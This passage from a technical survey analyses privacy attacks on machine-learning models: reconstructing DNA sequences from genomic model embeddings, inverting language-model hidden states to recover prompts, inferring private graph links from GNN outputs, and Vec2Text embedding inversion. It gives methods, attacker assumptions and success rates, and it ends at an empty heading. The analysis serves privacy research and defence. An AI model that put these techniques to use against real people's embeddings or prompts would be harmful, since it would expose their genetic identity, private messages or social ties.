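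The table shows the average similarity between the true and recovered sequences, based on the number of single-letter changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. Random guesses based on letter frequency score 34 to 44 percent.

| DNA model | 10 letters | 25 letters | 50 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 56% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| Evo 2 | 67% | 99.7% | 93% | 67% |
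| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 98% | 98% | 88% | 68% |

For DNA sequences of 25 letters, the decoder for Evo 2 recovered 96 percent without error, and the decoder for DNABERT-2 recovered 0.2 percent. The models differ in size, design, training data and how they divide DNA into tokens, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the gap.

A person's DNA is mostly identical to the reference genome, so recovering an ordinary stretch may reveal nothing about them. Kreuer and colleagues therefore checked 338 stretches of 25 letters that contained a personal variant and did not appear in the decoder's training data. The decoder recovered 96 percent of them exactly from Evo 2, 73 percent from Nucleotide Transformer v2 and none from DNABERT-2.

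In another test, the attacker already had the genomes of 1,000 candidates and tried to pick out the victim. The attacker decodes the victim's embeddings from several places in the genome, compares each result with every candidate's DNA and picks the candidate with the highest total similarity. If the attacker knew where each stretch came from, and the stretches came from places where people often differ, 32 places were enough to identify 99 percent of people from Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer v2 embeddings, while DNABERT-2 embeddings required 256. An attacker can therefore identify someone by combining many imperfect reconstructions, even if the decoder almost never gets a whole sequence right.

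The attack needed 512 randomly chosen locations for the first two models and 4,096 for DNABERT-2. When the attacker also had to work out the locations by matching the recovered sequences to the reference genome, the attack failed almost completely for DNABERT-2. It still reached 99 percent for the other two models, with 64 and 128 locations chosen because people commonly differ there. An attacker can therefore identify almost everyone or almost no one from the same embeddings, depending on what the attacker knows about the locations and the candidates.

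### Why a later layer can be easier to attack

The number of bits by which seeing v reduces uncertainty about the input x is their *mutual information*, I(x; v). If a model computes a later representation v₂ entirely from an earlier one v₁, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(x; v₂) ≤ I(x; v₁)

Suppose x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so it carries 2 bits of information. If the first layer outputs only the absolute value of x, 1 bit remains. The next layer can keep or discard that bit, but no calculation on an output of 2 can show whether x was 2 or −2.

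The inequality limits what an ideal attacker could learn, but a real attack may still do better on the later layer. Unzipping a file adds no information but makes the document easier to read. Similarly, a later layer may arrange its information so that a search gets stuck less often or a decoder needs fewer examples.

If the reported success rate is higher on a later layer than on an earlier one, an attacker with the model's parameters can do at least as well with the earlier layer's vector. They can run it through the layers in between and use the more successful attack on the result. An attacker without access to those layers can't do this.

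The inequality also applies only when v₁ contains everything that goes into v₂. In a language model, the first-layer input at the last position identifies only the last token and its position. Later layers mix in information from the other positions, so the last position's vector can reflect the whole prompt. It may therefore hold more information about the prompt than the earlier vector at the same position, but no more than the earlier vectors at all positions together.

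This exception matters for the DNA embeddings because each is an average over positions, and a model doesn't compute a later average from an earlier one. In a smaller test with sequences of 25 letters, Kreuer and colleagues trained decoders on several layers of each model. For Evo 2, similarity rose from 57 percent at block 7 to 73 percent at block 26, then fell to 37 percent at block 31. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, similarity was highest at layer 15, one of four layers tested. For DNABERT-2, it fell steadily with depth. The averages from different layers may differ in how much information they contain, in how easy they are to decode, or both.

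The amount of data used to train the attack matters. With 100,000 training sequences per length, the attack on block 26 of Evo 2 scored 73 percent. In the main experiment, which used about 1.9 million sequences of 25 letters and many more of other lengths, it scored 99.7 percent on the same block. The attack trained on less data therefore missed much of the information in the embedding.

A test on Llama-2, a language model with 32 layers, shows the same gap when the attacker has the vectors at every position. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, applied one white-box attack at four depths to 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The F1 score measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, with 100 as a perfect match:

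| Layer | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.6 | 48% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 32% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4% |

The F1 score rises between layers 16 and 24, but the inequality rules out extra information at layer 24 as the reason. Dong and colleagues observed that the search at layer 16 stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 kept improving until about 30,000. They also found more stray foreign words in the text recovered from layer 16, but did not establish the cause.

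The model computes its outputs from the vectors at layer 32, yet earlier attacks that use only next-token probabilities or generated text had F1 scores of 75 and 76 on the same prompts, well above the white-box search's 56. Those attacks use decoders trained on many other prompts, whereas the search uses no such data, and this prior knowledge helped more than the extra information in the vectors.

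### Whether depth protects a prompt

Users who can't fit a large language model on one computer can pool their machines and have each one run some of the model's layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines a participant who runs the assigned layers correctly but saves the vectors that arrive from the previous machine. The model is public, so this attacker has its parameters as well.

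The attack first searches for input vectors that would produce the saved ones, keeping them close to the vectors of real tokens. It then recovers the prompt from left to right. At each position it tries the ten tokens nearest to the search result and ten more that a smaller language model predicts as likely, and keeps the one whose representation best matches the saved vector.

On airline reviews sent through the 80-layer Llama-65B, the attack recovered 93.2 percent of tokens in the correct position after 16 layers and 87.5 percent after 64. The share of names and other keywords that it recovered completely fell from 77 to 66 percent. After 60 layers, it recovered 88.4 percent of tokens, while three earlier attacks recovered 0.4, 14.8 and 22.8 percent. The earlier attacks' results alone would therefore overstate how much protection depth gives.

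Theory also gives reason to doubt that depth removes the information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard model of this type gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last position. The proof treats the difference between the two vectors as an analytic function of the model's parameters, which must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Some parameters do separate the prompts, which rules out the first case, and ordinary training from random starting values almost never reaches a set of zero volume.

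For these models, the two sides of the data-processing inequality are therefore equal at every layer, as long as the attacker has the vectors at all positions. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth functions inside the model, so quantisation, for instance, could still make two prompts produce the same vector. Moderate rounding may give little protection, though. Qu and colleagues found that their attack remained accurate when participants rounded the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits made the attack much less accurate but also badly damaged the generated text.

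Nikolaou and colleagues also turn the theorem into an attack, SIPIT. The vector at each position depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it. An attacker with the parameters can therefore try first tokens until one produces the first vector exactly, then keep that token and do the same for the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token prompt requires at most 500,000 trials, even though there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts. The attacker doesn't need to know what people usually write, because the vectors determine every token.

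Słowikowski and Majewski tested a related attack on the last layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The attack searches for the best input vector at each position, then checks the nearest tokens. It recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly when it checked up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5 percent with twice as many search steps and up to 10,000 tokens. Checking 10,000 tokens covers about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which is fairly close to an exhaustive search. On 100 prompts, SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and recovered all of them.

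In these attacks, the attacker can tell whether a recovered token is right, because a correct token reproduces the stolen vector almost exactly and a wrong one leaves a far larger error that carries over to later positions. Someone who reconstructs a face from a classifier has no such check, because many wrong images get a high score. The errors in the prompts reconstructed from GPT-2 were mostly common function words, so a failed reconstruction could still reveal the sensitive part of a message.

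These results suggest that the low score at Llama-2's last layer is due more to the attack than to the layer's depth. Dong and colleagues search for all the tokens at once, while the more successful attacks check tokens from left to right. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and prompts differ. But Llama-65B is much larger than Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter version, so size alone can't explain the low score.

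Most of these attackers have both the parameters and a vector for every token. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. An attacker without the exact parameters can sometimes recover much of the prompt. Qu and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-65B to which the user had added private adjustments. They recovered 85 percent of tokens by alternately estimating the prompt and the adjustments.

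When a model's parameters are unknown, Dong and colleagues first compare its vectors with those of public models, since many private models are modified versions of public ones. If they find a match, they use the public model as the surrogate. Otherwise they send their own prompts to the target and train a second network to translate the resulting vectors into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, that network reached an F1 score of 81.6, comparable to their white-box attack. Unlike the white-box attack, this method requires query access and prompts similar to the victim's.

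## Graphs: recovering private links under different assumptions

An attacker who recovers a prompt can check each token against the stolen vector before moving on to the next, but links in a graph have no such order. Ten people form 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible friendship graphs, or about 35 trillion. Most attacks on graphs therefore end with a score for each pair of nodes, and researchers judge the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a random linked pair ranks above a random unlinked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

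### Eight attackers who see only scores

He et al. attack models that assign each node in a graph to a class. For example, a social network might use another company's software to train a model that detects fake accounts, then send the company the model's confidence scores for debugging. The company could use those scores to infer which users are friends.

Besides the scores, an attacker may have any combination of:

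- the attributes of every node, and the class labels of a few
- part of the graph, which in the experiments was half of the links
- a shadow dataset, meaning a different graph whose attributes and links the attacker knows

These combinations give eight attackers, partially ordered in the way described earlier.

The weakest attacker has only the model's scores for each node. Since linked nodes tend to get similar scores, the attacker measures the distance between two nodes' lists of scores and treats close pairs as likely links. He et al. tried eight distance measures, and the best was correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the lists. If three people get scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the distance is 0.03 between the first two and 1.74 between the first and third, so the attacker would guess that the first two are friends. This attack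 reached an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, a network of research papers and their citations, but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, one of five chemical datasets.

An attacker who knows the attributes can train a second network, g, that ignores links. If two nodes are closer in the target's scores than in g's, a link may be the reason, so the attacker can rank pairs by

d(f(u), f(v)) − d(g(u), g(v))

where d is the distance between two lists of scores. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of links from the effect of similar attributes, but it was never the best method. Comparing the attributes directly, which doesn't use the target at all, worked best on six of the eight datasets, and comparing the target's scores worked best on the other two.

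An attacker who knows part of the graph can train a small neural network on the node pairs in it. The network's inputs include all eight distances, the entropy of each node's scores (how evenly they are spread) and class-by-class combinations, such as the product of the two nodes' scores for each class. These combinations contributed most to the result. They may let the network learn which classes tend to link to each other, which a single distance can't express.

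An attacker with a shadow dataset trains a graph neural network on it, learns how the scores of linked and unlinked pairs differ, and uses that difference to predict links in the target graph. The two graphs may have different numbers of classes, and their lists of scores may then differ in length, so the attacker can use only inputs that don't depend on the length, such as distances and entropies.

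The table gives the AUC of all eight attackers on Citeseer. The shadow dataset is Cora, another citation network.

| Other knowledge | Without part of the graph | With part of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Attributes | 0.878 | 0.981 |
| Shadow dataset | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Attributes and shadow dataset | 0.969 | 0.977 |

To show the value of knowledge, He and colleagues compare an attacker who has only attributes, scoring 0.878, with one who has all three kinds of knowledge, scoring 0.977. That comparison exaggerates the gain. All eight attackers see the target's scores, so the one with only attributes could ignore the attributes and reach 0.959. The attacker with all three kinds could ignore the shadow dataset and reach 0.981. The attack that used all three scored lower because it dropped the class-by-class combinations to make the two graphs compatible.

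The conclusion that part of the graph helps most and a shadow dataset least is clearer on ENZYMES, where the AUC rose from 0.635 with scores alone to 0.747 with the best shadow dataset and 0.882 with part of the graph. The attack technique mattered just as much. With attributes and part of the graph, the attack reached 0.891, but adding the best shadow dataset reduced that to 0.698.

If the attacker has only a shadow dataset, a badly chosen one can also make the attack less accurate than using none. When He and colleagues used the chemical dataset AIDS as the shadow for the citation network Citeseer, the AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.959 for the attack with no shadow dataset. They found that a graph from the same field usually works better, probably because such graphs have similar structures. But the best shadow for the chemical dataset PROTEINS_full was Citeseer, by a tiny margin. A real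 attacker would have to choose without knowing the true links, so results for the best shadow dataset are somewhat optimistic.

Hiding some of the scores weakens the attack more on some datasets than on others. When the model returned only the two highest scores for each node, the AUC for an attacker who had part of the graph fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS.

### How many of the suspected links are real

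He and colleagues turn distances into yes-or-no answers without any known links by sorting the distances into two clusters and treating the pairs in the closer cluster as linked. On Citeseer, this found 99.1 percent of the links, and 78.8 percent of the pairs it flagged were linked. But the test set had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while links are rare in most real graphs.

The two percentages imply that the method flags about 27 percent of unlinked pairs. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,327 papers and 4,676 links in Citeseer, which leaves about 5.5 million unlinked pairs. If the same rates held across the whole graph, the attacker would find about 4,600 real links mixed with nearly 1.5 million false ones, so only about 3 in 1,000 flagged pairs would be real links.

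The attack is more dangerous to someone the attacker already suspects of having a particular relationship. An attacker who thought a link had a 50 percent chance of existing would be 79 percent sure of it after the method flagged it. AUC doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on how common links are.

A test on Pubmed, a third citation network, suggests why false links are so common. The AUC was only 0.608 among pairs with a correlation distance below 0.01, and 0.535 among pairs between 0.01 and 0.02. AUC usually drops when a test covers a narrow range of distances, but these are the pairs the attack ranks as most likely to be linked. The attack seems much better at identifying papers in the same group than at identifying which of those papers cite each other.

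### Models that accept new nodes

The models that He and colleagues attack are transductive, meaning they can classify only nodes in their training graph. The attacker submits a node's identifier, and the model computes the scores from the node's true neighbourhood, including any link the attacker wants to find. An inductive model can also classify new nodes, such as people who join a social network later. The user describes the node and its neighbours in each query.

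*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can recover links from the training graph of such a model. The attacker knows the attributes of two nodes but not whether they are linked, so the queries must omit that link. In the weakest version of the attack, the attacker describes each node alone, with a link only to itself. In the stronger versions, they add known neighbours up to one or two steps away.

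The model therefore computes the scores without the missing link. The link can affect them only through the parameters, which the owner fitted to the training graph. The attacker can also learn from a shadow dataset how attributes, scores and links are usually related. Wu and colleagues assume that this dataset comes from the same source as the private one, a stronger assumption than in the earlier study, where a chemical dataset could stand in for a citation network.

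The paper defines ten attacks. Three use only the model's scores, from queries that include no neighbours, one step of neighbours or two steps. Three more also compare the two nodes' attributes. The other four add graph features, such as the number of neighbours the two nodes share, with or without the attribute comparison. These four need at least one step of neighbours, since an attacker who knows no links can't count shared neighbours.

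Wu and colleagues compared the attacks with ordinary link prediction, which uses attributes or graph features but not the model. On DBLP, one of six datasets, an attacker who knew none of the links outperformed the comparison methods by 14.2 percent in AUC. Attacks that combined the scores with other information outperformed the comparison methods by 6.5 percent on average. The attacks also depended less on the two nodes having similar attributes, so they could find links that ordinary prediction misses.

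LinkTeller, a 2022 attack on inductive models, assumes that the owner knows all the links among the nodes of interest and uses them to answer each query, while the attacker supplies the attributes. The attacker slightly changes one node's attributes, queries the model again and sees which other nodes' scores change. In a two-layer network, a change can spread at most two links, so a node whose scores stay exactly the same is probably further away. Wu and colleagues consider LinkTeller's assumptions strong, because the attacker has to query the same nodes repeatedly and the owner has to fill in the links each time. But an attack based on influence should, in principle, work even when linked nodes have little in common, which is an advantage over one based on similarity.

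### Released embeddings and explanations

Some organisations release node embeddings instead of scores, for example so that another company can use them to recommend products. Zhou and colleagues describe two early attacks, from 2020 and 2021, that recover the links from embeddings with a decoder trained on other graphs. The attacker needs the embeddings and suitable graphs for training the decoder, but not the model's parameters. In a 2022 attack, the attacker starts with even less, a single embedding of an entire graph, and tries to infer the graph's general properties, whether it contains a particular smaller graph, or its full set of links.

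Explanations can reveal links more directly. Some explanation methods for graph models return the part of the graph that most influenced a prediction. If that part includes private links, the user can read them.

### Whether the parameters contain the graph

He et al. limit their attackers to queries because they think white-box access already reveals the graph, on which the model's architecture is often based. The 2021 attack GraphMI and the later MC-GRA both assume that the attacker has the parameters but still has to find the links. The disagreement is over whether an attacker who has the model also has the graph.

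In the graph convolutional layer H′ = σ(ÂHW), training adjusts only the weights W. The matrix Â, which contains the links, is an input. Each paper in the Cora citation graph has 1,433 features and belongs to one of seven classes, so a two-layer network with 16 hidden units needs 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 weights. This number doesn't depend on how many links the graph has, and a file with only the weights contains no list of links.

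A transductive service that answers queries from a node's identifier alone is different, and He et al. are right about it. Such a service must have Â available, so anyone who copies the entire running system also gets the graph and doesn't need an attack.

GraphMI's assumption fits someone who downloads an inductive model released without its training graph, or gets a transductive model's weights but not its data. If they also have the private nodes' features, they can run the model on any set of links they choose and see the output. But it's not always obvious which files are safe to share. A graph attention network, for example, computes a separate weight for each linked pair, so a saved table of those weights would list the links.

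### GraphMI and MC-GRA: testing a guess at the graph

In GraphMI, the attacker has the nodes' features and labels and the target model's parameters, and tries to recover the links between the nodes. They start with a guess at the adjacency matrix, run the model on it, and adjust the guess until the predictions agree with the known labels.

*On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to attackers who see more of the computation. Its K can be any subset of the node features X, the labels Y, the embeddings H and the predictions P. An attacker might know the features and labels beforehand but gets the embeddings and predictions from the model, so K mixes prior knowledge with what the model exposes.

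The attack, MC-GRA, compares two chains of computation that use the same parameters:

- with the true links A: X → H → P
- with the guessed links Â: X → Ĥ → P̂

The attacker can compute everything in the second chain and may have seen parts of the first. They adjust Â until the second chain resembles the first in those parts.

In a toy example, three people have attribute values of 1, 0 and 0, and a layer replaces each value with the average of the person's own value and their friends' values. The attacker sees 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A single friendship between the first two people would give these results, while one between the first and third would give 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the attacker had seen 1, 0 and 0, they could tell that the first person had no friends in the group, but not whether the other two were friends, because the average of two zeros is still zero.

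MC-GRA maximises

α₁D(H, Ĥ) + α₂D(P, P̂) + α₃D(Y, P̂) − α₄S(Â)

and leaves out the terms for anything the attacker lacks. D measures how strongly two sets of values depend on each other. In practice it asks whether nodes that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. S is largest when the entries of Â are close to 0.5, so subtracting it pushes the search toward a clear yes or no for each pair. The α's are weights. During the search, the entries of Â can take any value between 0 and 1, and the attack adds random noise so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor guess.

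The search has to store and adjust a number for every pair of nodes. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, which is manageable, but a social network with a million members has about 500 billion. An attacker would first have to narrow down the pairs in a graph of that size.

#### What each kind of information adds on Cora

Before running MC-GRA, Zhou and colleagues measured how well each item in K reveals the links on its own. They scored each pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors. On Cora, the AUC was 0.781 for features, 0.766 for embeddings, 0.712 for predictions and 0.815 for labels.

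They conclude that the model's outputs generally reveal more about the links than the original data do, except on Cora, where the features and the labels each did better than both outputs. An attacker can use the features or labels without the model. On USA, a network of airports and flight routes with no node features, the embeddings did better than the labels, 0.850 against 0.728.

The next table compares MC-GRA on Cora with a simple average of the inner-product scores:

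| What the attacker has | Average of the scores | MC-GRA |
|---|---|---|
| Features and embeddings | 0.781 | 0.864 |
| Features and predictions | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| Features and labels | 0.849 | 0.896 |
| Features, labels and embeddings | 0.849 | 0.905 |
| All four | 0.849 | 0.904 |

Averaging in the embeddings doesn't help, probably because the features produce much larger inner products, which dominate the average. MC-GRA also uses the parameters and does better in every row. But once the attacker has features, labels and parameters, the embeddings raise the AUC by only 0.009, and the predictions add nothing further.

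MC-GRA also outperforms GraphMI on citation networks. Without node features, GraphMI reached 0.802 on Cora and 0.759 on Citeseer, while MC-GRA, using only labels, reached 0.864 and 0.853. On AIDS, both attacks were close to guessing, and GraphMI did slightly better, at 0.575 against 0.525.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models are usually more vulnerable, but their results for graph convolutional networks on Cora offer little support for this. A two-layer network was 79 percent accurate and a six-layer one only 25 percent, yet MC-GRA's AUC with all four kinds of information fell only from 0.905 to 0.892. An attacker with the features and labels can do well even against a model that has learned little.

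#### Why the white-box attack can look weaker than a black-box one

With all four kinds of information and the parameters, MC-GRA reached 0.931 on Citeseer. He and colleagues reached 0.959 on the same dataset with scores alone. The two studies trained their targets differently, which may explain some of the gap, but how they compare nodes probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues' inner-product test reached only 0.743 with Citeseer's predictions.

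The inner product of two nodes' scores increases with confidence as well as similarity. Two nodes with identical scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have an inner product of 0.38. Two nodes with scores of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have an inner product of 0.56, so the test ranks them as more likely to be linked, although their scores differ. Correlation distance ranks the identical pair first.

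A white-box attacker who has the predictions could also run He and colleagues' attack. MC-GRA's results therefore understate what such an attacker could achieve, at least on Citeseer, and the inner-product test is a weak substitute for the earlier attack it is meant to represent.

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2023 that solving MC-GRA's objective well enough would extract all the information K contains about the links. In the 2026 paper, they keep only the upper limit that follows from the data-processing inequality, and describe reaching it as idealised and rare in practice.

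### When linked nodes are unlike each other

All attacks that look for similar scores or labels rely on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. In Cora, 81 percent of links join papers on the same subject. In *heterophilic* graphs, most links join nodes of different classes. On a university website, for instance, a student's page might link to courses and professors more often than to other students. Zhou and colleagues tested three such graphs of web pages from Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, where 9 to 19 percent of links join pages of the same class.

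An attacker who ranks pairs with matching labels above all others has an AUC of

(1 + h − s) / 2

where h is the share of linked pairs with the same label and s is the share of unlinked pairs with the same label. Cora's AUC of 0.815 and h of 0.81 imply that s is about 0.18. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, has an even higher h of 0.91 but an AUC of only 0.705. It has just two classes, so about half of the unlinked pairs also match. In Texas, h is 0.13 and the AUC is 0.347. An AUC below 0.5 means that matching labels are evidence against a link.

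Such a ranking still contains information. Turning it upside down changes an AUC of 0.347 into 0.653. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised graph in which pairs of the same class are linked with probability p_in and other pairs with probability p_out. Knowing the classes of two nodes provides at least

2α(1 − α)(p_in − p_out)²

of information about whether they are linked, where α is the chance that two random nodes share a class. The square removes the sign, so the guaranteed minimum is the same whether links favour like or unlike nodes, as long as the gap is the same. The bound is loose for most real graphs, but it explains why a heterophilic graph isn't safe just because a similarity attack fails on it.

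#### Replacing similarity with disagreement

The extended attack, MC-GRA+, adds a term that favours links between nodes with different predicted classes. It gives each pair the score

1 − pᵤ · pᵥ

where pᵤ and pᵥ are the two nodes' lists of confidence scores. For scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the result is 0.26. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), it is 0.74. The attacker computes these numbers before the search and rewards guesses that agree with them. This requires access to the predictions, and poor predictions can mislead the attack.

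The score also treats all pairs of different classes alike. If students' pages often link to courses but rarely to research projects, the score does not capture that difference. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, reducing labels to "same" or "different" loses nothing only if all same-class pairs are equally likely to be linked, and so are all pairs of different classes.

The following results are for a graph convolutional network and an attacker with all four kinds of information. The reversed figure is one minus the AUC of the averaged scores. Zhou and colleagues report MC-GRA and MC-GRA+ under one heading, so the last column doesn't show how much the new term contributed.

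| Graph | Links within a class | Average of the scores | Same ranking, reversed | MC-GRA or MC-GRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 0.849 | 0.151 | 0.904 |
| Wisconsin | 19% | 0.593 | 0.407 | 0.781 |
| Texas | 13% | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.721 |
| Cornell | 9% | 0.328 | 0.672 | 0.674 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight Cornell, where the AUC more than doubles, but an attacker could do almost as well by reversing the simple ranking. The attack therefore adds little on Cornell beyond knowing to reverse the ranking. It adds much more on Texas and Wisconsin.

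#### A model designed for such graphs

An ordinary graph convolutional network averages each node with its neighbours, which can make classes harder to tell apart when neighbours belong to different ones. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance. It classified 94 percent of the Texas pages correctly, compared with about 62 percent for the ordinary network.

The more accurate model doesn't always leak more. When the attacker had features and embeddings, the attack's AUC was higher against GPR-GNN than against the ordinary network on Texas (0.844 against 0.752) and Cornell (0.843 against 0.697), but lower on Wisconsin (0.701 against 0.835). Giving the attacker the labels as well lowered the AUC against GPR-GNN on Cornell from 0.843 to 0.677. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search has trouble matching the labels and the embeddings at once. The attacker could avoid this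 problem by ignoring the labels.

The GPR-GNN results also show how a weak test can make a model look safe. On Cora, the inner-product test on the model's predictions had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. But the model was 79 percent accurate, and papers with the same label are much more likely to cite each other, so checking whether two papers had the same predicted class should have beaten guessing. The test probably failed because of how it turned the predictions into scores for pairs.

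#### Knowing which way the evidence points

With MC-GRA+, the attacker also needs to know whether links in the private graph tend to join similar or dissimilar nodes, because the attacker must decide how much weight to give the new term, and a wrong choice could push the search in the wrong direction. The attacker might learn this from a public graph of the same kind, or from a few known links if the attacker also knows the labels. For example, of 20 random links in the Texas graph, about 17 would join pages of different classes.

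## Comparing attacks on images, graphs and text

Someone who attacks a graph model needs to know whether linked nodes tend to be alike. Someone who inverts text embeddings needs to know which model produced them, and someone who attacks a face classifier needs to know which class to target. All of this is prior knowledge, so one table can describe all three attackers.

The table covers GMI as Zhang and colleagues ran it without a damaged photograph; the weakest version of link stealing from He and colleagues; and Vec2Text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023). Auxiliary data are part of the prior knowledge but have their own column because the attacker has to collect them.

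| Attack | Interface | Prior knowledge | Auxiliary data | Target recovered | Cost | Condition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Parameters | The victim's class | Unlabelled photographs of strangers | A likeness of someone in the training set | Training a generator, then 7,500 search steps per person | Public photographs unlike the private ones |
| Link stealing | Confidence scores | Node identifiers; linked nodes tend to be alike | None | Whether two nodes in the training graph are linked | One query per node, one comparison per pair | Linked nodes with different scores, or many unlinked nodes with similar ones |
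| Vec2Text | The victim's embedding, and queries to the embedding model | Which model made the embedding | 5 million passages (for 32-token texts) | A text that the model processed | Up to two days of training on four graphics cards, then up to 50 rounds of queries per text | Long texts, or texts unlike the training passages |

### Which differences come from the attacker and which from the data

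The interface column mostly reflects researchers' choices, so the table doesn't show that attacks on faces need white-box access and attacks on text don't. GMI uses parameters to recover faces, but RLB-MI and BREP-MI recover them from scores or labels alone. Link stealing recovers a graph's links from scores, while MC-GRA recovers the same kind of links using parameters. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, Song and Raghunathan attacked text embeddings in 2020 both with and without the model's parameters.

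The auxiliary data column varies more with the type of data. On graphs, an attacker can rank pairs of nodes using only the rule that linked nodes are alike, because the attacker only has to decide whether each pair is linked. Attackers on images and text need many examples, or a model that someone else has trained on them, because no short rule describes what a face looks like or which words make a sentence.

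The target column also depends on what the model does. Fang and colleagues note that attacks on images and graphs mostly target classifiers, while attacks on text mostly target models that generate text or compute representations. GMI therefore recovers a typical likeness of a person, while Vec2Text recovers one particular text. DiffMI reconstructs faces from embeddings, so in this respect it is closer to Vec2Text than to GMI. Researchers would have to give both attackers the same kind of signal to find out whether faces or texts are easier to recover.

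The computation these attacks need differs mainly in when it happens. GMI repeats its search for every person, while Vec2Text does most of its computation once per embedding model. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-small, which took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, or roughly 308 GPU-hours. Spread over a stolen database of a million texts, that is about 1.1 seconds of one card's time per text, plus the correction rounds, but an attacker with a single stolen text still needs the full 308 GPU-hours. This difference comes from the technique rather than the type of data, since an attacker on faces can also do the computation in advance by training an inverse network or a surrogate.

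### What carries over

In all three domains, an attacker who gets less from the model has to make up for it. BREP-MI makes up for the lack of scores with thousands of extra queries. Vec2Text also depends on queries. A version that Morris and colleagues trained to revise its guesses without embedding them again recovered 4.2 percent of passages exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0 percent for the version with feedback. Zhou and colleagues' survey describes a 2024 attack that needs no queries to the embedding model, but the attacker must already have a small leak of the private data to train a surrogate.

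Extra queries don't help in the same way against a transductive graph model. The model always returns the same scores for a given node, so an attacker who has queried every node learns nothing new from further queries. If the owner hides some of the scores, the attacker needs stronger prior knowledge instead, such as the nodes' attributes.

A mismatched prior also weakens attacks in every domain. GMI lost 21 percentage points when its public face images came from a different collection. For an attacker on Cora who knew the nodes' attributes, using a chemical dataset instead of a citation network as the shadow dataset lowered the AUC from 0.956 to 0.568.

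Vec2Text, trained on Wikipedia passages, exactly recovered 92 percent of new Wikipedia passages but only 26 percent of clinical notes of the same length, embedded by the same model. The mismatch between the training text and the clinical notes probably explains much of that drop, although the notes are also full of abbreviations and may be harder to recover whatever the training text. Elaasar and Lopes trained their attack on web passages and recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions from OpenAI's embeddings but only 9.8 percent of short code snippets. Code may also be harder to recover whatever the training text, and texts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens.

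### What changes with the kind of data

Attackers in each domain need a different kind of prior. For images, the prior is usually a learned generator. For text, it is a language model, whose trained weights favour plausible sentences. For graphs, it is often one or two assumptions that fit into a formula. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, GraphMI looks for the guessed links Â that minimise

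(error on the known labels) + α × ½ sum over i, j of Âᵢⱼ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² + β‖Â‖

where xᵢ holds the features of node i and dᵢ is its number of links. The second term expresses homophily, because a guessed link costs more when the two nodes' features differ. The third expresses sparsity, because every guessed link adds to the cost. Together they do the job of the penalty R in the image search.

Graph priors are easy to write down, but they can mislead an attacker more than image priors can. A face generator trained on the wrong photographs usually makes the search less successful, but assuming homophily in a heterophilic graph can make an attack worse than guessing, as Zhou and colleagues found with the labels of the Texas web pages.

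The search also differs, because text has to change in discrete steps. Vec2Text replaces the whole guess at each step, and its beam search keeps the new versions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the wrong birth date and town. The second had the right year but still the wrong day and town. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly. The attacker could then be almost certain of success, because different texts rarely have identical embeddings.

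Links are discrete too, and the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A graph of N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 possible links, so 1,000 nodes give 499,500 yes-or-no unknowns and 2,000 give 1,999,000. By contrast, a 64-by-64 colour photograph has 12,288 unknown values however many people are in the training set, and a text twice as long has only twice as many tokens. Link stealing keeps the problem manageable by judging each pair of nodes separately, but the attacker then can't use patterns that involve several links, such as the tendency of two people with many mutual friends to know each other.

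### Why the success figures can't be set side by side

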